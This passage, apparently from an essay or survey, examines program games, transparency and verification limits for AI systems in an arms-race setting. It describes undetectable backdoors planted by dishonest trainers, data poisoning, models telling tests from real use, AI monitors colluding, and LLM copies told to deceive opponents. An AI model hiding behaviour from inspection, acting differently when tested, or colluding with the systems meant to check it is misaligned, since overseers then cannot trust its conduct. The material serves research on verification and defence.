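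Seen this way, the program game relaxes the realist assumption of anarchy more than the assumption of uncertainty about intentions. Its rules require each player to act through the program it has shown, and no authority enforces such a requirement between states. If a government published its decision program but kept the power to overrule it, other states would still have to judge what the officials with that power intend, which is the problem Rosato describes. An AI system acting for itself is a more promising case, because the same weights produce both its actions and any aims it has. Even then, the code others have read binds the system only if it is the code that runs, and only until someone changes it.

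## What happens when each side sees only part of the other?

In most real encounters, neither side sees the other's complete program. A company may let outsiders question its model while keeping the weights secret, or a negotiator may know only which firm built the other side's system. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cases like these. They worry that AI systems assigned to check on one another will collude instead, so mutual cooperation in their experiments represents a bad outcome, whereas a realist reading the same results would hope for cooperation.

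### Beliefs in place of code

In this version of the game, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. A belief is a list of programs that the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. The players learn nothing about each other if every program produces the same belief, and they learn everything, as in the ordinary program game, if each program is identified with certainty. Between these extremes, a belief can be vague or even misleading, but a player cannot forge it, because it depends on the program the player actually submitted.

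A program also needs a rule for acting on a belief. Duclaux and colleagues convert an ordinary program by having it work out, for each candidate, whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that candidate. The program then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level between 0 and 1, called its caution.

Suppose a converted DupocBot assigns a 60 per cent probability to its opponent being another DupocBot, 25 per cent to CooperateBot and 15 per cent to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates at caution 0.8 and defects at caution 0.9. Unlike the original, a converted DupocBot can be exploited, since a DefectBot that happened to produce these probabilities would get a payoff of 3 at caution 0.8.

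### Changes the other side cannot see

A player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be a substitute program that plays that action on receiving that belief and produces the same belief in the opponent as the original did.

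Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the original game, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise.

1. Suppose that programs P and Q are in equilibrium, and that P plays action *a* while Q plays action *b*.
2. Suppose that P's owner would have done better with another action, *x*, against *b*.
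3. Since the owner has undetectable deviations, there is a program R that looks the same as P to Q and that plays *x* on the belief P received.
4. The owner submits R instead of P. Q receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*. R receives the same belief that P did, because Q has not changed, so it plays *x*.
5. The owner has gained by switching, which contradicts the assumption that P and Q were in equilibrium. So *a* must be a best reply to *b*, and by the same argument *b* is a best reply to *a*.

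Players can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, because if two programs were cooperating, either owner could substitute one that looks the same to the other program but defects, and get a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

How much the players know about each other does not affect this argument. An inspector might know a system's author, size, training data and everything it did last year. If the system's owner could change what it does in the current encounter without changing any of these, the knowledge would support no cooperation that the original game did not already support.

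The same reasoning applies to the security game. If an aggressor can always submit a system that looks peaceful to the inspector, it is as likely to pass inspection as a peaceful actor, so a clean inspection leaves the probability *p* of facing an aggressor unchanged. Rosato makes nearly the same complaint about declarations of good will. Two actors who already know each other to be peaceful might still both show restraint, since neither gains by arming, but the inspection would have contributed nothing to it.

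Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where an inspector tries a program on chosen inputs without seeing its code. A program that passes every test can still do anything on the inputs the inspector did not try. Testing therefore deters a player only if the program cannot tell the real encounter from a test, and researchers have already measured some ability to tell the two apart in language models. Testing random inputs from a huge range doesn't solve the problem if the real encounter has some recognisable mark, such as a live connection to a weapon.

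### How much transparency was enough

The theorem does not cover inspection that catches some deviations and misses others, as real inspection often will. Duclaux and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the eight programs they had used for full transparency. Four of these are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The fifth, TitForTatBot, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot, and against some of the others.

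The experiment used two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs are hard to tell apart if they act alike against most of the eight opponents; with syntactic signals, they are hard to tell apart if a few edits would turn one's code into the other's. In both cases, the belief centres on the true program and spreads over similar ones, more widely when transparency is low.

Transparency here is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, identifying it takes three bits of information, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits of uncertainty, roughly as much as if there were three equally likely programs.

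The researchers varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step and each level of caution, they computed every equilibrium exactly. They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
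| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the thresholds, as it does under full transparency.

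Caution in the experiment corresponds only loosely to the stakes in the security game, because the experiment uses the Prisoner's Dilemma and sets caution by hand instead of deriving it from the payoffs. In the security game, an actor had to be two-thirds sure of the other side to show restraint when the payoffs were mild, and about 96 per cent sure when they were severe. In the experiment, raising caution from 0.6 to 0.9 more than doubles the transparency that behavioural signals must supply. An actor that demanded certainty, as the strict form of the realist premise implies, would be at caution 1, where only full transparency helps.

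In the experiment, inspection can fail to help even when every deviation is detectable. No two of the eight programs act alike against every opponent, so with behavioural signals each produces a slightly different belief at any transparency above 0, and every switch of programs is detectable in principle. Yet at caution 0.8 and transparency 0.47 the programs all still defect, because they respond only when a belief crosses their caution level. Undetectable deviations are enough to return the players to the original game, but so are detectable ones that do not change what the other side does.

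The thresholds should not be applied to real systems, because they come from a preprint about eight toy programs in which all the players know that the opponent is one of the eight. Two pairings also depend on an unsolved problem. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof about DefectBot finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's length limit. The same problem arises with EBot. The figures above assume that no such proof fits. If such proofs do fit, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, separated by gaps where it is not.

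Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether cooperation that is possible with some transparency always remains possible with more. Greater transparency exposes more deviations, but it also changes the inputs that every program acts on.

### A single number

Players can cooperate with very little information about each other if it is the right information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players whose programs, called policies, observe only a single number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the players might infer it from knowing that the same code base produced them both.

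Their simplest example adds one point to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each player submits a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

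Now let one player lower its threshold to 1 − *s*, for some small *s*. The gap is now *s*, so this player cooperates only if the noise is at most 1 − 2*s*, which happens with probability 1 − 2*s*. The other player still has its threshold of 1 and cooperates with probability 1 − *s*. With the original payoffs, where cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, the deviating player averages

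3(1 − *s*) − (1 − 2*s*) = 2 − *s*,

which is less than the 2 it had before. It saves a little by defecting more often, but loses more because its policy now looks different and the other player's policy responds.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for players who see only a measure of how different they are. With a suitable measure, these players can reach the same range of outcomes as players who read each other's full code, even if the measure only takes the values 0 and 1. One bit can therefore be enough, provided that it changes whenever a player departs from the agreed policy.

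A cruder view may also help players avoid the unfair bargains that full transparency permits. For symmetric games like this one, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under reasonable conditions on the similarity measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could submit an exact copy of the other's policy, and no policy is more similar to it than a copy.

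All of this depends on measuring how similarly the policies make the decision at hand. Even if two systems have the same maker and identical weights, one can be peaceful and the other not if their owners have given them different instructions. If the measure ignores the instructions, changing them is an undetectable deviation, so the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues applies.

### Finding cooperation by training

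Systems trained for their own advantage may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each side −1 and full defection −5. They trained the two networks alternately, each to improve its own payoff against the other's current policy. The 26 runs from random starting points generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

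In 28 further runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against copies of itself and against randomly generated policies. This taught it to cooperate with similar opponents and move towards defection as opponents became less similar. In 26 of these runs, the networks then unlearned some of their initial cooperation and settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77.

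A simpler model explains part of the difficulty. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each program with an adjustable number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus γ times the other player's number, so the coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number slightly in whichever direction raises its own payoff, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

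Suppose each player starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect. If one player's adjustment raises its own probability of cooperating by a small amount δ, the other's rises by γδ. With the payoffs used here, the player loses δ from its own extra cooperation and gains 3γδ from the other's, so it benefits from the adjustment if γ is above 1/3. For the payoffs that Todorov and colleagues use (5, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold is 3/7, and their simulations matched it closely.

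This threshold applies only to small steps. At γ = 0.7, small steps from the middle lead towards mutual cooperation at the top of the allowed range, where both numbers are 5. But a player who then jumped to the bottom of the range, −5, would defect about 82 per cent of the time while the other still cooperated about as often. The defector's average payoff would rise from 3 to about 3.9. Todorov and colleagues confirm that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium at this coupling, though it is at γ = 1.5. Training could therefore appear to have made two systems reliable partners even though either could still gain by making one large change towards defection.

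They also let small neural networks learn the coupling itself. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, while those that started with no response to either number did not do so reliably. Each kind had only five runs, and the model gives both players full access to each other's numbers. Still, the result agrees with Oesterheld and colleagues'. In both experiments, cooperation depended on someone first setting up the systems to respond to each other, and rival developers might have to agree to do that.

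### When looking costs something

Inspection also takes time, computing power and skilled people. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice decides whether to trust an AI system that acts for someone else. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), calls that person Bob and gives convenient payoffs. If Alice trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. We assume both get 0 if she walks away.

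Without simulation, Bob would have his system defect whenever Alice trusted it, so she walks away. Suppose that, at a cost *c*, she can find out exactly what the system will do, and that it defects with probability *d*. If she trusts it blindly, she gets 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average. If she simulates first and trusts it only when it will cooperate, she gets 20(1 − *d*) − *c* on average. The two averages are equal when *d* = *c*/100.

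There is an equilibrium at this point. With *c* = 7, Bob's system defects 7 times in 100, the same rate as in the example of Kovařík and colleagues. Alice trusts blindly one time in five and simulates otherwise, which makes defection worth 100 × 1/5 = 20 to Bob, the same as cooperation. She averages 11.6 and he averages 20, both far more than if she had walked away.

Some defection remains even though the simulation is perfect. If Bob's system never defected, Alice would have no reason to run simulations, and once she stopped, Bob's system would gain by defecting again. Ticket inspectors on trains face the same problem. Lowering the cost of simulation, *c*, reduces defection in proportion, but only free simulation eliminates it. If *c* rises above about 16.7, Alice does better by walking away, and the opportunity is lost.

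Higher stakes reduce defection in this example. If Alice lost 1,000 instead of 100 when betrayed, the rate of defection at *c* = 7 would fall to 0.7 in 100, because she would have more reason to check. Higher stakes make restraint harder to justify in the security game, but the effect differs here because Alice can check with certainty. If her simulations sometimes missed a defection, a larger loss would again make trust more dangerous.

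Bob also has a reason to make checking easy, since he averages 20 when the cost of simulation is low enough for Alice to take part and 0 when it isn't. He might design a system that is easier to understand, or pay for part of the simulation. A peaceful state that wanted others to trust its AI systems would have a similar incentive. But Kovařík and colleagues show that in some other games, the ability to simulate helps one player and harms the other, or harms both.

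### Language models as readers

Few people would have the patience to read every program their AI systems might meet, so other AI systems would probably do much of the reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They used 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. They asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, then ran the programs to check the predictions.

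They also tested whether the models relied on helpful names and comments. In the obfuscated version, they removed the comments and replaced variable and function names with meaningless strings, but left the logic intact. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models, all of which reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
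| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did as well or nearly as well on the obfuscated code, so they were mostly following the logic. Reasoning before answering mattered more for some models, and raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models did significantly worse on programs that use random numbers.

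An accuracy of 87.6 per cent would be useful in some versions of the security game and inadequate in others. If a reader made both kinds of error equally often, it would be about seven times as likely to judge a program peaceful when it is peaceful as when it is aggressive. Starting from even odds, this ratio would need to be only 2 under the mild payoffs, but 22 under the severe ones. The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better on the same test. But the test is easy in one respect, since it involves a single, known opponent.

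Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy submitted a program to play ten rounds, and could read the program its opponent had submitted in the previous stage. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. The copies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they collect. If the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

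Copies instructed to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation into their programs and sometimes borrowed their opponent's methods. Copies instructed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. When the researchers modelled how a mixed population would evolve, the copies told simply to maximise their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable.

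The programs' use of their opponents' code during play was highest in the first stage, then dropped sharply as most of them stopped reading it and relied more on the opponent's moves in earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. These strategies can sustain cooperation without access to code, so the cooperation in these experiments is weak evidence for the value of transparency. States facing a possible first strike may not get enough rounds to learn this way.

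The obfuscation in the test is also milder than anything a rival would attempt. Renaming a variable does not disguise what a program computes, and the people who wrote the 239 programs had no reason to mislead a reader. A hostile author could find a kind of program that the reader tends to get wrong and submit one of those, and the average accuracy of 87.6 per cent would then be a poor guide to whether the reader would judge it correctly.

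## Can a program prove how another program, or its own successor, will behave?

A hostile author can exploit a reader that guesses, but not one that insists on a valid proof. If a reader has proved that a program never attacks first, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or how cunning they were. This is how DupocBot stays safe. Logicians and computer scientists have found several limits on what such a reader can prove. These limits don't show that AI systems can never be verified, though people sometimes cite them together as if they did. Most of them rule out only certainty of some kind. One of them, under certain assumptions, also rules out evidence, which is a much bigger problem for an actor who would settle for good odds.

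### No general test of behaviour

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

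No checker can take any program, always finish, and correctly report whether that program will ever attack. Suppose one existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and attacks only if the checker reports that it never will. Whichever answer the checker gives about Contrary would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

A checker might still be right about every program that anyone wants to use. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers, is always right, and accepts all programs. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and DupocBot works well with such a checker because it defects when it has no proof. A reader can also refuse to deal with programs that were not designed to be checked. The theorem does not apply to a program that must act within a fixed time on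 one of a finite list of inputs, since a checker could in principle try every input. A single pass through a neural network is like this, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops.

The program's author could find the proof and leave the reader only to check it, which is mechanical and usually far easier. Duclaux and colleagues worked this way when they formalised their results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AI models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but nobody has to trust those models because a small core program in Lean checks every theorem. A state that wanted to reassure a rival could hand over its system with a proof of the system's good conduct, if such a proof exists and someone can find it.

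### Proofs about neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a number if it is positive and output zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, which a verifier can handle quickly. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early tool for such proofs, showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But no known method can find counterexamples, or rule them out, quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for drastically simplified networks.

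These results describe the worst case, and actual networks are often easier to verify. *Reluplex* proved several properties of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 on-off units, so there are about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns, but the tool can rule out huge groups of patterns together and needs to split them only occasionally. Some of the original proofs took seconds and others took days, and a few attempts never finished.

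Researchers now compare their tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

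The networks in the competition ranged from about a hundred weights to 138 million, but the proofs required differ greatly in scope. Some problems require a proof that covers every situation the network could face. One set does this for controllers whose situation is fully described by two to six numbers, and those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The image problems usually require only a proof that no tiny change to one particular photograph will alter the network's answer, and such a proof does not cover any other photograph.

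Current language models use a design called the transformer. One set of problems in the competition involves two transformers that classify images, each with around 70,000 weights. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to analyse them, and they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights is more than a million times larger.

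Size is not the only difficulty. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any text would make a transformer that reads text and returns a verdict return a given one. If the transformer computes with unlimited precision, no algorithm can answer this in every case. With a fixed number of digits, as on a real computer, an algorithm exists, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. This is worse than being NP-complete, because mathematicians can prove that no method is fast in every case, whereas for NP-complete problems they only suspect it. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results leave room for incomplete methods, which sometimes return no answer.

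Another option is to restrict the inputs the system can receive. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that checking a language model on every text up to some length is infeasible unless the set of texts has a structure, such as a formal grammar, that a proof can use. Two air-defence systems that exchange messages in a rigid format might meet this condition, but a system that negotiates in ordinary language would not.

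Developers can also train networks to make proofs about them easier, but the resulting networks perform worse. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. On a standard collection of small pictures, one of them classified 84 per cent correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent correctly. A verifier could prove that 66 per cent of the pictures were both classified correctly and safe from very slight tampering. When the designers asked for protection against tampering four times as strong, the figures of 84 and 66 per cent fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Even with these networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds. A state that relied on provable systems might therefore have worse systems than its rivals.

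A verifier also needs an exact statement to prove. In a program game, "the program outputs 'cooperate'" is such a statement. Nobody has translated "this system does not intend aggression" into a condition on a network's output numbers, and doing so would probably be hard, because Rosato defines intentions as plans for threatening or using force over years. A proof that a system never issues a launch command on its own would be valuable, but it would not show whether the system is manoeuvring its owner towards a war.

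A proof greatly reduces the chance of unexpected behaviour but doesn't eliminate it, because the tool that produces the proof can be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or unsupported, against one from the winner. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the computer that runs it rounds every result, so the network could behave differently from the proof in very close cases.

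### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

The difficulty so far has been that proofs take a lot of work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a trainer who deliberately hides something. For example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. Without the key, the model seems to work exactly as the bank ordered.

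If the bank can only run the model, the firm can hide a backdoor in any kind of model. No inspector with a feasible amount of computing power could find even one application on which the altered model and the honest one disagree. More worryingly, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for certain simple kinds of network, among them some with a single hidden layer, even an inspector with full access, including to the weights and training data, cannot tell an altered network from an honest one. The trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

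These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Encryption relies on similar assumptions, so this is not much of a weakness. The narrow range of networks is a more serious restriction, since the full-access result does not cover language models trained in the usual way. Later theorists have tried to widen that range. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger form of undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the inspector's computing power.

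A backdoor of this sort is an undetectable deviation. An aggressor could hand over every weight in its system, and whoever read them could not tell whether the system contained the planted behaviour. But the result concerns what a skilled and dishonest trainer can do, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides aggressive behaviour this well by accident.

How the trainer plants the behaviour also matters. Most backdoors in research on language models come from poisoned data, training examples that teach the model to respond in a special way to some trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on such examples cannot gain the kind of advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography. The training process has to learn from the examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with equally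 many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. The owner of a misbehaving model may be able to collect some after an incident, but an inspector of a rival's weapons system probably can't, and would not want to wait for an incident. The proof also does not cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training or directly through the weights, so the earlier result still holds.

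A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. Each of the three additions has about a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

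This works because addition has a regular structure that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. The 2024 methods likewise require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. Loan risk might roughly follow such a pattern, but it is hard to imagine that the right response to a border incident would.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a more general account of which kinds of function can be protected against backdoors whose trigger is a random input. Defenders with realistic computing power can protect some kinds that they could not have learned from examples, but not kinds rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so it would be unwise to assume that they can be protected.

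The inspector could instead check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer might use cryptographic methods to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The inspector would supply the random numbers, or both sides would generate them together, so that a dishonest trainer could not tamper with them. The proof would take considerably more work than the training. The two sides would also have to agree on the procedure beforehand, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder if the trainer's own expertise goes into the design. Rivals who had already built their systems in secret could not use this method.

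### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

An AI system that had to judge its own successor, or a modified version of itself, would face a limit that comes from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. The limit would apply even if no behaviour were hidden and computing power were plentiful.

A reasoner that trusts its own proofs should ideally be able to prove, for any statement, that if the statement is provable then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved or refuted. If a system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

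The claim "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this claim would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and that its more capable successor would follow the same rule, also using T. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, because if it could foresee them all it would have little need for a successor. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe, which is difficult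 to give for the following reason.

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To conclude that everything the successor does will be safe, the agent must know that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. The agent does its reasoning in T, so T must prove, for every possible action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
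4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T also proves outright that the action is safe.
5. The argument therefore succeeds only if T proves every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones, in which case its proofs are worthless.

The agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It cannot even approve of staying switched on until tomorrow, because tomorrow's version of itself is such a successor.

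An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T together with an extra axiom stating that T can be trusted. An agent that reasons in T+1 can complete the argument for a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that started with ten such axioms could approve a line of ten successors, each with one axiom fewer, and the last of them could approve none. The reasoning systems would get weaker with each successor, although the successors are supposed to become more capable.

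Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on ways to avoid this loss, and found that trusting one's successors too freely also causes problems. For example, an agent that must make sure somebody eventually presses a button might prove that its successor will see to it, and so leave the button alone. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

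Another response is to replace proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described the logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. If its probabilities are treated as betting odds, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited stake. Such a reasoner comes to trust its future self, roughly in the sense that its current probability for a statement, on the supposition that it will later give that statement more than 90 per cent, is at least about 90 per cent. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the reasoner does not have to prove that its later beliefs are true.

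This is a real advance on the strict version, but its practical value is modest. The guarantees hold in the long run, with no indication of how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, so an agent could trust everything its successor will believe about mathematics and still not know what the successor will try to achieve.

### The same limit between two programs

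The same obstacle arises when one program reads another. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues had to let it search for the second proof in a stronger formal system.

FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot will cooperate. To predict this from FairBot's code, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must in effect prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use PA+1, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both proofs, it could not cooperate even with a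 copy of itself. Using still stronger systems for the second proof would let it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

Actual programs have to limit the length of the proofs they look for, and then a stronger system no longer solves the problem, because a proof that the search failed may not fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with their own contrary program, AntiBot, which looks for a proof, up to some length *k*, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If a proof of length *k* could always establish that a search of length *k* had failed, there would be such a proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it. Confirming that a search fails can therefore take a longer proof than any the search considered.

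How much longer is an open question. For any particular *n*, Peano Arithmetic can prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But listing them all is infeasible, since an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10^100 strings of length 100. Logicians know that the length of the shortest proof must grow at least as fast as some small power of *n*, but they do not know whether about *n* symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, and some of their pairings depend on it.

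The simplest of these involves CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot and cooperates with everybody else. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If that proof fits within DupocBot's limit, both cooperate and get 2 each. If not, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperated, and gets 3.

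DupocBot could escape this by using a much larger limit than its opponent, but two rivals can't both have the larger limit. This suggests that a system with more computing power could read a weaker one more easily than the reverse. In the experiments, though, whether the doubtful proofs fit made little difference to the overall result under full transparency. Even assuming they fit, 95.9 per cent of simulated populations ended in full cooperation.

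### Acting without a proof

CupodTrollBot also shows that a program's behavior can be known even when another program cannot prove it. DupocBot may be unable to prove, within its limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, but anyone who reads a few lines of code can see that it will. The reader assumes that arithmetic is consistent, which is a good reason for belief even though arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For any fixed proof length, a logical inductor likewise comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the absence of a contradiction.

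An actor in the security game does not need a proof either. It needs the probability of facing an aggressor to be below 1/3 with the mild payoffs, or below 1/23 with the severe ones. Ordinary testing can greatly lower this probability. If a system would attack in one of every hundred situations it will really face, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that 500 independent trials in such situations would reveal no attack. Rice's theorem, the complexity of verification and Gödel's theorem do not weaken this evidence. They would matter to an actor that demanded certainty, but such an actor would already arm for other reasons.

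Undetectable backdoors are different because they make the evidence itself unreliable. If the author has made the system attack only on a secret signal, the 500 trials would not reveal it, and under the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues, neither would reading the weights.

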